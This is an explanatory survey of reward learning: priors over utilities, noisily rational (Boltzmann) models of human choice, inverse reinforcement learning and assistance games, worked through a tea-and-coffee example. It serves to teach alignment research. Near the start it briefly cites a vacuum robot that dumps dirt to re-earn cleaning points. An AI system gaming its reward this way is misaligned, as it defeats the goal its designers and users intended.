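# Modelling human behaviour in reward learning: priors over utilities, models of rationality and predictive models

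## How a machine infers what a person wants from what the person does

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer a person's goals from evidence, mostly the person's actions. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down themselves. Reinforcement learning, the usual method for training a machine to act over many steps, needs a numerical score to maximise, and a score that looks sensible can produce bad behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that scores points for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely. Because people's actions depend on what they want, observing them is a possible alternative to guessing at the score.

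What a person does depends only loosely on what the person wants. Someone who drinks coffee in the morning may like it better than tea, may have run out of tea, or may have picked up the wrong tin while half asleep. A machine that observes only the choice of coffee needs an initial assumption about what people tend to want, and another about how wants lead to actions. If it also has to plan around the person, it needs to predict what the person will do next.

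### The three parts

A utility function $U$ scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. It is usually called a reward function when it gives a score at each step. Much of the research models the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward function behind observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy.

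A machine that does this with probabilities, and then acts on the result around people, uses three parts:

- The prior over utilities, $Q(U)$, takes in a candidate utility function and gives out the probability that the machine attaches to it before it has seen the person do anything.
- The rationality model, $Q(a \mid U)$, takes in a utility function and gives out a probability for each action $a$ that a person with those wants might take. Every assumption about human competence, error and bias sits here.
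- The predictive model, $P(a)$, takes in the situation, and usually a record of past behaviour, and gives out a probability for each action. It need not mention utilities at all.

The letters come from the online discussion of *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* by Stuart_Armstrong (2016). Names vary across the field, and Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call the rationality model the "model of behavior". An IRL algorithm inverts this model, so somebody has to supply it before the algorithm can run. Common models assume that the person always acts optimally, comes within a fixed margin of the optimum, or takes better actions with higher probability (noisy rationality).

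We can directly check only $P(a)$, by seeing whether the person takes coffee tomorrow. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, stress that nobody ever observes a person's values or reward function directly. A machine can therefore observe millions of actions and still have no example of a person's true utilities.

### Bayes' rule for utilities

Suppose the machine sees the person take action $a$. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probabilities over utility functions after the machine has taken the action into account:

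$$Q(U \mid a) = \frac{Q(U)\,Q(a \mid U)}{\sum_{U'} Q(U')\,Q(a \mid U')}$$

A utility function gains probability if it made the action likelier than the candidates did on average, and loses probability if it made the action less likely. The denominator has a meaning of its own:

$$Q(a) = \sum_{U} Q(U)\,Q(a \mid U)$$

This is the behaviour that $Q$ implies, the probability that the machine would have given to the action beforehand using only its prior and its rationality model. So $Q$ already contains a forecast of what the person will do, which need not agree with $P(a)$.

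Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied Bayes' rule to reward functions. They assumed that the person, whom they called the "expert", is trying to maximise total reward and follows a policy that doesn't change over time. Because the policy is constant, the probability of a whole record of behaviour is the product of the probabilities of the separate actions, so the machine can update on them one at a time.

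They also gave a small example of why a single best guess is not enough. An expert keeps returning to a state where the chosen action leads to one of three states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The behaviour would look the same whichever of the three the expert valued, so a posterior assigns some probability to each possibility.

The machine can act without settling on a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, once the machine has stopped observing the person, the policy with the lowest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the average of the candidate reward functions, each weighted by its posterior probability.

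### A worked example: tea and coffee

Suppose a machine has two candidate utility functions, one for a person who prefers tea and one for a person who prefers coffee. Its prior is 0.7 for tea and 0.3 for coffee. Under its rationality model, people pick their preferred drink 80% of the time and the other drink 20%.

Before any observation, $Q$ assigns a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 to the person taking coffee. When the person takes coffee, the posterior probability that they prefer it rises from 0.30 to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. This one observation makes coffee the more likely preference, though not by much.

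How far the cup moves the machine depends on the rationality model. If people picked their preferred drink 95% of the time, the same cup would raise the probability to 0.89. If they picked at random, it would stay at 0.30, because the choice would carry no information about the preference. A longer run of coffees, with the original 80% figure, has this effect:

| Coffees in a row | Probability that the person prefers coffee | Probability of coffee next morning, according to $Q$ |
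|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.80 |

The middle column approaches 1, while the right-hand column levels off at 0.80. Suppose a long record shows coffee on 90% of mornings. Nine coffees and one tea are enough to put the odds on a preference for coffee at about 28,000 to one, so the machine has almost nothing left to learn about the utility function. It still forecasts coffee on only 80% of mornings, because the forecast is an average of 0.8 and 0.2, weighted by the posterior, and so cannot exceed 0.8. More evidence about utilities cannot close the gap between 80% and 90%, because the rationality model causes it.

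The problem also arises with less consistent people. If the record shows tea and coffee equally often, the evidence for each preference cancels exactly, so the posterior returns to the prior of 0.30 and $Q$ forecasts coffee on 38% of mornings, when the true figure is 50%.

The error doesn't matter for a machine that pours the drink, because it needs only the preference, which it has inferred correctly. But a machine that stocks the cupboard for a 30-day month needs to predict behaviour, and it will buy enough for 24 coffees when the person will drink 27. Its designer can change the 80% in the rationality model to 90%, or leave $Q$ alone and add a predictive model that forecasts 90% from the record. That predictive model would be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether the person likes coffee, since they might prefer tea and work in an office with only a coffee machine.

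### Why infer utilities instead of copying behaviour

If a predictive model can forecast behaviour without a theory of what the person wants, a designer might have the machine do whatever the person would have done. This is imitation learning. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a policy directly to recorded situations and actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts behaviour cloning with IRL, using the example of an expert's routes through a city. Behaviour cloning might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, whereas IRL looks for the reward function that best explains the routes.

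If the street to the right closes, a machine that has learned how the driver trades off time, distance and hills can plan another route, whereas the cloned policy has only a habit tied to that intersection. Ramachandran and Amir give this as a main reason for preferring IRL, because a machine that has the reward function can compute a new policy when the environment changes. Lazzati and Metelli consider robots that learn from demonstrations in a simulator and then have to work in the real world, where the dynamics differ and the constraints are tighter.

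Economists developed much the same argument independently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and gives the example of the Danish tax on new cars, which has been among the highest in the world for so long that past behaviour alone gives little basis for predicting the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what the same consumers would do under other rates. According to their model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

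The other reason to infer utilities is to do better than the person. In the coffee example, a machine that copies the record pours tea one morning in ten, while one that has inferred a preference for coffee pours coffee every morning. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what the person values, and a machine that copied the behaviour would buy cigarettes. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes an extreme version of this approach, in which an AI learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it.

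But this improvement depends on the accuracy of the rationality model. The same record of choices could come from a person who sometimes chose tea by mistake or from one who likes an occasional change. Pouring coffee every morning is better than copying if the tea was a mistake, but if the person likes the change, copying is right and the inferring machine has treated a preference as an error.

IRL's advantage over behaviour cloning also shrinks when the environment stays the same between learning and use. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two in a single environment where actions have predictable results and each method's assumptions hold. The error of both methods scales as $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of features in the reward function and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. This result suggests that inferring rewards is worth the extra effort mostly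 when the rewards will be used in new settings. Even then it can fail, because, as Lazzati and Metelli point out, many reward functions fit the same behaviour and can lead to different policies once the environment changes.

Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps used IRL on 110 million trips to estimate a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. They know of no larger published real-world use of IRL.

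### From inverse reinforcement learning to assistance games

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave early algorithms that assumed the observed behaviour was optimal. They found that many reward functions fit any given policy, and chose the one that most sharply distinguished the observed policy from other policies. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a machine could perform nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's own standard, even without recovering the true reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) added an explicit prior and dropped the assumption of an infallible expert. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from noisy human data and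 learned route preferences from 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. In all of this work the machine watches and the person acts as if alone. Fern and colleagues (2014), and then Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), modelled the person and the machine acting together in the same task.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified two problems with plain IRL. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that watches a person get coffee and adopts the inferred reward function will try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. The second, harder problem is that IRL assumes the person acts efficiently, but the efficient way to do a task is often a poor way to teach it. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee does better to explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are than to make one quick cup in front of it.

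Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which most later work calls an assistance game, is a game in which a human and a robot act in a shared environment. At the start, the initial state and a reward parameter $\theta$ are drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees $\theta$. At each step both players observe the state, choose actions, see each other's choice and receive the same reward, which depends on $\theta$. The robot therefore benefits from learning what the human wants, and the human benefits from making that easy to learn, although the game has no explicit rules about teaching or learning. In one simulation from the paper that introduced CIRL, an expert's demonstration taught the robot little beyond where the highest reward was. A demonstration chosen for its teaching value visited both high-reward points and gave the robot a better estimate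 of the whole reward function.

The distribution over $\theta$ corresponds to $Q(U)$, and the human's policy, which gives a probability for each action under each $\theta$, corresponds to $Q(a \mid U)$. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that how an action changes the robot's belief therefore depends on the human's entire policy, including what the human would have done under other goals. In the coffee example, the choice between the 80% and 95% figures likewise affected how the action changed the belief.

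For years researchers could solve these games only when there were around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to building houses in the video game Minecraft, where the assistant does not know which of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses the person has in mind. The assistant was first tested with a simulated person on houses it had not seen in training. The simulated person working alone completed 71% of the house with 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair completed 80% and the person needed 158 actions. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than without it, and they rated it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation. The two assistants differ in their whole training method, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of reasoning about goals. The prior over utilities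 came from an existing dataset of houses, from which the researchers drew each goal, and no such dataset exists for most of what people want.

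## The prior over human utility functions

The Minecraft researchers could draw their prior from a dataset of finished houses. Designers of machines that learn what people want from a flight, a meal or medical advice usually have to build $Q(U)$ from something else. They have to choose which utility functions to include (the hypothesis class) and how much probability to give each one.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) study an assistant that recommends one of three flights, learns which one the user preferred, and repeats this for five rounds. Each candidate utility function is a weighted sum of a flight's departure time, duration, number of stops and price, where each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The hypothesis class therefore contains at most $5^4 = 625$ functions. It leaves out some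 ordinary preferences, such as wanting to leave around midday, because a single weight on departure time can only favour earlier flights or later ones.

### Small weights and zero weights

The effect of the prior is easiest to see in odds. For two candidates $U_1$ and $U_2$ and a series of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{Q(U_1 \mid a_1,\dots,a_n)}{Q(U_2 \mid a_1,\dots,a_n)} = \frac{Q(U_1)}{Q(U_2)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q(a_i \mid U_1)}{Q(a_i \mid U_2)}$$

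In the tea and coffee example, people pick their preferred drink 80% of the time, so each coffee multiplies the odds on a coffee preference by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Here is the posterior probability of a coffee preference for four different priors:

| Prior probability | After 5 coffees in a row | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.998 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.999 | above 0.999 |
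| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.51 | above 0.999 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each cup multiplies the odds by four, so ten cups are enough to overcome a prior of one in a million, but a prior of zero stays at zero however many cups are observed.

Data can correct a low prior probability only if the candidate utility functions predict different behaviour. Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.9 to a person liking the taste of coffee and 0.1 to their wanting the caffeine, and the kitchen stocks ordinary coffee and herbal tea. Under either hypothesis, the person would take the coffee 80% of the time, so the odds would still be 9 to 1 after a thousand mornings. If the kitchen switches to decaffeinated coffee and black tea, someone who likes the taste would still take the coffee 80% of the time, but someone who wants caffeine would take the tea 80% of the time. Two black teas in a row would then move the odds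 to 16 to 9 in favour of caffeine.

### Lists of features with weights

Most reward learning uses a hypothesis class like the one for flights. The designer supplies a list of measurable features $\phi$, the utility function is the weighted sum $w \cdot \phi$, and the prior is a distribution over the weights $w$.

A uniform prior makes all weights within some bounds equally likely and rules out the rest. Evans and colleagues used bounded uniform priors for a person's utilities, beliefs and biases. A Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior allows any weight but makes large ones very improbable. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), a framework for inferring the objective behind a language model's behaviour, uses a Gaussian centred on zero with the same spread for every feature, so that no feature starts out more important than another. Ramachandran and Amir recommend a Gaussian or a Laplacian prior when most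 states of the world probably have negligible reward. The Laplacian has a sharper peak at zero and thicker tails, so it suits a person who cares a lot about a few things.

The prior can also encode knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir simulated adventure games in which an agent searches a dungeon for treasure, and reasoned that similar situations tend to have similar rewards. For example, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. They encoded this with an Ising prior, a formula from the physics of magnets that ties each state's reward to those of its neighbours. Inference with this prior recovered the true rewards significantly better than inference with uniform or Gaussian priors.

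Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms without an explicit prior often have an implicit one. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000 returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, if the expert acts optimally and the machine knows the expert's whole policy. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) showed that most earlier IRL algorithms also have implicit priors.

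A prior that centres every feature's weight on zero can still favour some options over others. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, tested a zero-centred Gaussian prior on seven sets of real survey and travel data. Before seeing any of a person's choices, it predicted 25.8% of choices correctly in a Swiss travel survey, compared with 35% for guessing, and 21.6% for London trips, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worse than guessing because it favours options with extreme features. If price were the only feature, a positive weight would make the most expensive option best and a negative weight would make the cheapest best, so a mid-priced option would never be best.

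Weighted sums also can't represent a utility that rises and then falls as a feature increases, as the midday traveller shows. A Gaussian process, which is a prior over smooth functions, can represent one. For reward functions with many parameters, the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an algorithm that splits the problem into parts and puts a prior on the ways of splitting it, so nobody has to fix the number of parts beforehand. Both methods still use only the features that the designer listed.

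### Joint priors over rewards and policies

The 80% in the coffee example is itself a guess about the person. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, let the machine learn it together with the rewards. They put a prior on reward functions and, for each reward function, a second prior on the policies that a person with those rewards might follow. In the notation used here, with $\pi$ for a policy,

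$$Q(U, \pi) = Q(U)\,Q(\pi \mid U)$$

In the experiments, the second prior was a distribution over a single number, $\eta$, which sets how reliably the person picks the better action. The designer supplies this distribution as well as one for the rewards. The machine can then compare two explanations of an odd choice, that the person has an unusual preference or that they choose unreliably.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested this on randomly generated environments and mazes, averaging over 100 runs, with a simulated demonstrator who made mistakes. Their main method produced a policy that did better than the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own reward function, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. Ramachandran and Amir's method did not improve on the demonstrator on average. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis attributed this to its "very restrictive prior", but did not test that explanation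 separately. Their own prior had an advantage in this test because the true rewards came from the same family of distributions.

With a joint prior over rewards and $\eta$, more of the inference also depends on the prior. In this model $\eta$ multiplies the value of each action, so doubling every reward and halving $\eta$ produces exactly the same behaviour. Observations therefore cannot distinguish a person who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly from one who cares half as much and has twice the $\eta$.

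### Priors learned from other people

If records of other people's choices exist, the designer can estimate the prior from them. Designers usually use a hierarchical model, which treats each person's utility weights as a draw from a population distribution and estimates that distribution's mean and correlations. The correlations let the machine use a person's answer to one question to learn something about their preferences on questions it never asked.

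Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, learned such a prior for an assistant that adapts its explanations to the reader. Their benchmark has 100 problems each in medicine, mathematics, common sense and social reasoning, with 50 simulated users per problem. The prior covers 15 criteria per problem, such as humour or formal definitions, and a typical user cares about only two to four. The assistant asks five questions, predicts the rest of the user's preferences, and passes the prediction to a language model that writes the answer. A score of 0 means the answer is as good as one written with no information about the user, and 100 means it is as good as one written with the user's full true preferences.

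Their method, whose learned prior has about 12,000 parameters, scored between 77 and 87 in the four areas. A language model with 8 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on the same preference data to ask questions, scored between 55 and 76. When the researchers removed the correlations between criteria, further questions added little. With the correlations, if a user rejects a conversational tone, the method will probably ask about formal definitions next.

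Using the population's average preferences without asking any questions gave scores between 72 and 82, so the five questions added only four to six points. Most of the benefit in this benchmark came from knowing what people want on average.

This approach needs many complete preference profiles from comparable people doing a comparable task. It will mislead the machine about a newcomer from a different population, and it can reproduce social biases from the data. The simulated users answered consistently, but Bose and colleagues expect real people to give noisier answers and change their minds.

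### Simplicity priors

A designer with no data and no feature list could, in principle, give each computable utility function a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The designer only has to choose a programming language. This prior is attractive because it gives every computable utility function a nonzero weight.

Each extra bit halves a function's prior weight, so a function that needs 100 more bits than its rival starts with odds of about $10^{30}$ to one against it. If each observation multiplies the odds in its favour by 4, as each coffee did, it needs only 50 observations to catch up. This again assumes that the two functions predict different behaviour. If they don't, the function with the shorter program keeps its advantage however many observations we make. A later section covers a proof that simplicity does not single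 out a person's true values.

No algorithm can find the length of the shortest program in every case, so any real system has to approximate it. The choice of programming language also matters, because switching languages can change the lengths by many bits, which can reverse the ranking when data are scarce.

### Priors drawn from language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so they are a natural source of a prior when nobody has surveyed the population. The main experiment in *Agentic-Priors* tested this with Qwen3-32B. Utility weights have no natural unit, so the researchers asked the model about money instead. For the Swiss survey, the model was given a short profile of a traveller and estimated how many francs that person would pay to save an hour. An answer of 30 francs an hour is half a franc a minute, so the weight on a minute becomes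 half the weight on a franc. The prior was a Gaussian around these estimates, and Bayes' rule updated it as the person made choices.

The comparison priors were the zero-centred Gaussian and a hierarchical model fitted to all the other people in the same dataset (a few hundred to about 1,200). The researchers held out 100 people per dataset. These are the percentages of choices that each prior predicted correctly before the machine had seen any choice by the person:

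| Choice | Zero-centred prior | Language-model prior | Population prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| New car, US | 33.6 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| New car, China | 36.3 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric or petrol car, US | 48.5 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Beer, US | 35.1 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Credit card | 51.0 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

The language model's prior did better than the zero-centred prior and worse than the population prior on every dataset. Arcanjo and colleagues worked out how many people a designer would have to survey to do as well as the language model. The number was between about 6 and 40, depending on the dataset, when they judged the prior by the probabilities it assigned. It was at most about six when they counted only correct predictions, except for beer, where it was about 65. On three of the datasets, the zero-centred prior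 caught up in accuracy after a single observed choice.

Most of the value came from general knowledge about the task. On four of the seven datasets, the model predicted slightly better without a profile of the person. The profile helped most with London trips, where it raised accuracy from 46.8% to 61.9%. All seven datasets are public and describe choices from 2019 or earlier, so the model's training data may have included their results, which would inflate its accuracy.

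The researchers also asked the model for a plausible range around each estimate, but the ranges it gave were far too narrow. They had to be widened about 16-fold before the machine learned from choices as fast as it did with a fixed-spread prior. An overconfident prior gives very little weight to utility functions that may well be true, so the machine needs many more observations to recover. The researchers dropped the model's ranges and used one fixed spread throughout.

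Here, people wrote the list of features and the language model filled in the weights. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a method in which a language model writes a whole reward function from a description of a robot's surroundings and goal. Learning then starts from this function.

A language model can also hold the prior internally and do the updating itself, though it seems to need special training. In the flight task, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters and no fine-tuning, agreed with an exact Bayesian calculation at about chance level. Fine-tuning on the users' true choices raised agreement to 69%. Fine-tuning instead on the Bayesian calculation's recommendations raised it to 84%, even though those recommendations were sometimes wrong about the user.

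### When the person cares about something that is not on the list

Suppose a person doesn't mind what they drink but likes to stand with a friend, who drinks coffee on four mornings out of five. The machine considers only two utility functions, a preference for tea and a preference for coffee. Starting from the original prior of 0.3 on coffee, it reaches odds of about 1,750 to one in favour of coffee after eight coffees and two teas. It also correctly forecasts coffee on 80% of mornings. Neither its confidence nor its accuracy reveals that the true utility function is missing. The mistake shows only when circumstances change, for example when the machine brings coffee to the person's desk and so removes the reason for the trip.

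This generally happens under Bayes' rule when the prior gives the true hypothesis zero probability. The posterior must still sum to 1, so with more data it concentrates on the candidate whose predictions come closest to the behaviour. The inferred utility function then puts the missing feature's weight on a listed feature that correlates with it.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied a milder version, in which the feature is on the list but the person taught it badly. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug might steer carefully around a laptop but forget about the distance to people. Ordinary inference would treat every part of the demonstration as equally deliberate, so it would infer a misleading weight for the distance to people and might give some weight to an apple that happened to lie near the path. The researchers rebuilt the prior feature by feature,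 keeping what the demonstrations had taught well, making the prior flat for features taught badly, and pulling it towards zero for features that a language model classified as irrelevant.

In simulation, the reshaped prior led to 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions to the simulated person, and 11.3% more after ten. It also helped significantly in a 12-person study in which the researchers told the robot which feature it had learned badly. The method takes the list of candidate features as given, so it could not have discovered a missing feature such as the friend at the coffee machine.

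Some researchers want to do without a fixed list. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that existing assistance games cannot represent open-ended, changing preferences, and proposes a version in which nobody has to list the possibilities in advance. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) combines a person's vague instructions with their actions to infer goals. With an open set of goals, it did significantly better than methods that used only the words or only the actions. Open-ended methods replace the problem of zero weight with a softer one, because the machine can only consider the right goal if something in the system proposes it. (Asking the person is another repair, and a later section takes it up.)

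### Acting where the data run out

Ramachandran and Amir's theorem about the average reward function also applies to a machine that has observed nothing. Its best policy is then the one that is optimal for the average reward function under its prior, but that average may not suit anyone. Bose and colleagues give the example of a physical therapist and a patient who both ask how to treat lower back pain. The therapist wants anatomical detail and the patient wants plain instructions, so an answer halfway between serves both badly.

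The prior's mean still matters long after the machine starts learning, because some features never vary in the behaviour it observes. Suppose a kitchen robot has a separate zero-centred prior on the weight of each feature, and all its demonstrations came from homes without pets. Its weight on keeping a knife away from a cat still averages zero, because under the prior the person is equally likely to want the knife near the cat or far from it. The robot will therefore carry the knife right past a cat to save a second, even though no demonstration showed that cats don't matter. A designer who thinks one of these preferences is much more likely has to build that into the prior's mean.

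The simulations by Merker and colleagues include a small example of this. Their method sometimes classed a well-taught feature as badly taught and reset its average weight to zero. The robot then started with a worse policy than the correct classification would have given it, and performed worse until the person's answers had replaced the lost information.

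## Models of people as noisily rational

In the coffee example, people picked their preferred drink 80% of the time, however strongly they preferred it. A more realistic model would have them slip less often when the difference matters more. The most widely used rationality model does this by making the probability of an action grow exponentially with its value:

$$Q(a \mid U) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,U(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\,U(a'))}$$

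The sum runs over every action open to the person. The number $\beta$, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks better actions. Papers call this the Boltzmann model, softmax or logit, depending on the field. With two options, the better one has these probabilities:

| $\beta$ | Options worth 1 and 0 | Options worth 3 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 58% | 73% |
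| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.99% |

At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of a mistake approaches zero. A negative $\beta$ describes someone who tends to pick the worse option. The 80% in the coffee example corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1.39 if the preferred drink is worth one unit more than the other.

### Where the formula comes from

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that the value of each option fluctuates at random, and that a person chooses the option with the highest value at that moment. This idea is known as random utility, and McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) surveys what economists had built on it. If the fluctuations are independent and all follow the same distribution, the choices fit the Boltzmann formula exactly when that distribution is the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed.

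R. Duncan Luce started instead, in 1959, from an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which holds that the odds between two options stay the same when other options become available. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, uses a slightly stronger version, in which the odds depend only on the difference in value. The odds of $a$ over $c$ must equal the odds of $a$ over $b$ times the odds of $b$ over $c$. So adding differences in value has to multiply the odds, and if better actions are always more likely, the odds must be an exponential function of the difference. In the table, a difference of 1 at $\beta = 1$ gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a difference of 3 gives 2.7 × 2.7 × 2.7, or about 20 to 1. Luce wanted to describe people, but Pitis offers the axioms as a standard for how artificial agents should choose, so the proof isn't evidence about human behaviour.

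The formula also follows from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, applies this principle to a person who settles for a good enough option, so that the average value of their choices falls short of the best by $\epsilon$. The most spread-out distribution with that shortfall is the Boltzmann distribution, and each $\epsilon$ corresponds to one $\beta$. With options worth 1 and 0, a shortfall of 0.27 gives $\beta = 1$ and a shortfall of 0.05 gives $\beta = 3$.

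The noise means different things in these derivations. In Thurstone's account, the person always gets what they most want at that moment, but in Milli's they fall short of it. McFadden adds that one person whose tastes fluctuate is formally equivalent to a series of different people with fixed tastes. Because the formula fits both changes of taste and mistakes, it doesn't show whether an occasional choice of tea in the coffee example was a mistake.

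### Noise and strength of preference

The figures 73% and 95% each appear twice in the table because the formula depends only on the product $\beta U$. This trade-off also arose earlier with Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's $\eta$, which plays the same role as $\beta$. Bierlaire points out in *Note on the scale parameter* that researchers commonly set the scale parameter to 1 before estimating the utility weights.

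This is harmless for some purposes. For example, $\beta$ cancels out of the number of francs a traveller would pay to save an hour, because that number is a ratio of two weights. But it matters when a machine compares people, because someone who picks the better option 95% of the time may care more than someone who picks it 73% of the time, or may just be more careful. It also matters when conditions change. If a person starts choosing in a hurry, a machine that keeps $\beta$ at 1 will infer that they care less about everything.

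### Sequences of actions

A drive across a city involves many choices, and the value of turning left now depends on what the driver does later, including any later mistakes. The usual way to handle this is maximum causal entropy, which Brian Ziebart introduced. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the method. It works backwards from the last step:

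1. At the last step, the value $G(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is simply its reward, $r(s,a)$.
2. The value of being in a state is a "soft maximum" over its actions, $V_t(s) = \log \sum_a \exp G_t(s,a)$.
3. One step earlier, the value of an action is its reward plus the expected value of the state it leads to, $G_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(s')]$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.
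4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 back to the start, the model gives each action the probability $\exp(G_t(s,a) - V_t(s))$.

There is no $\beta$ because the scale of the rewards absorbs it. (Most papers write $Q$ for $G$, which has nothing to do with the probabilities $Q$ used so far.)

Suppose the last choice is between actions worth 1 and 0. The soft maximum is $\log(e + 1)$, or 1.31, which is more than the better action is worth. The person's average reward is 0.73. The other 0.58 is a bonus the model includes for the entropy of the choice, which measures how unpredictable the choice is. Pitis interprets this bonus as the value of being able to choose.

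To learn rewards from demonstrations, the machine starts with an initial weight for each feature and computes the policy as above. It then compares the policy's average feature totals with those in the demonstrations. If real drivers spend more time on motorways than the policy does, it raises the weight on motorways, and repeats the process until the totals match. When the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy with matching totals gets as much reward as the demonstrators did, whatever the true weights are. Many policies may match, and the method picks the one with the most entropy. Gleave and Toyer show that, for weighted sums, this method is equivalent to finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable.

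The word "causal" means that the entropy at each step covers only the person's action, given what they know by then. The older maximum entropy method, used for the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, gives each whole route a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The two methods agree when every action has only one possible result, but the older one can make very bad predictions when results depend on chance. In an example from the primer, a safe path always reaches a goal worth 1, while a shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The shortcut is worth −49.5 on average. The older method treats the lucky trip as a route that the person could choose, and subtracts log 2, or about 0.69, from its total reward because it happens only half the time. If later rewards are discounted steeply enough, the method predicts that people will favour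 the shortcut.

Maximum causal entropy produces one best estimate of the rewards instead of a full posterior, but it is easier to scale. According to Gleave and Toyer, by 2022 methods based on it had worked in simulated robot control, while Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning had worked only in fairly simple environments.

### Corrections, commands and the off switch

People also show what they want by pushing a robot's arm away, telling it to avoid the rug or switching it off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models all of these as noisily rational choices. The designer has to supply the options the person was choosing from. The utility function $U$ scores only robot behaviour, so the designer also has to supply a "grounding" $\psi$ that translates each option into behaviour. The probability of option $c$ is then proportional to $\exp(\beta\,U(\psi(c)))$.

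| What the person does | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two paths | The two paths | The path itself |
| Demonstrates the task | Every possible path | The path itself |
| Pushes the arm | Every possible push | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Gives a command | Every command in the robot's repertoire | An even mix of the paths that obey it |
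| Switches the robot off, or doesn't | Off, or do nothing | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on |
| Rewards or punishes | Reward, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person expected |

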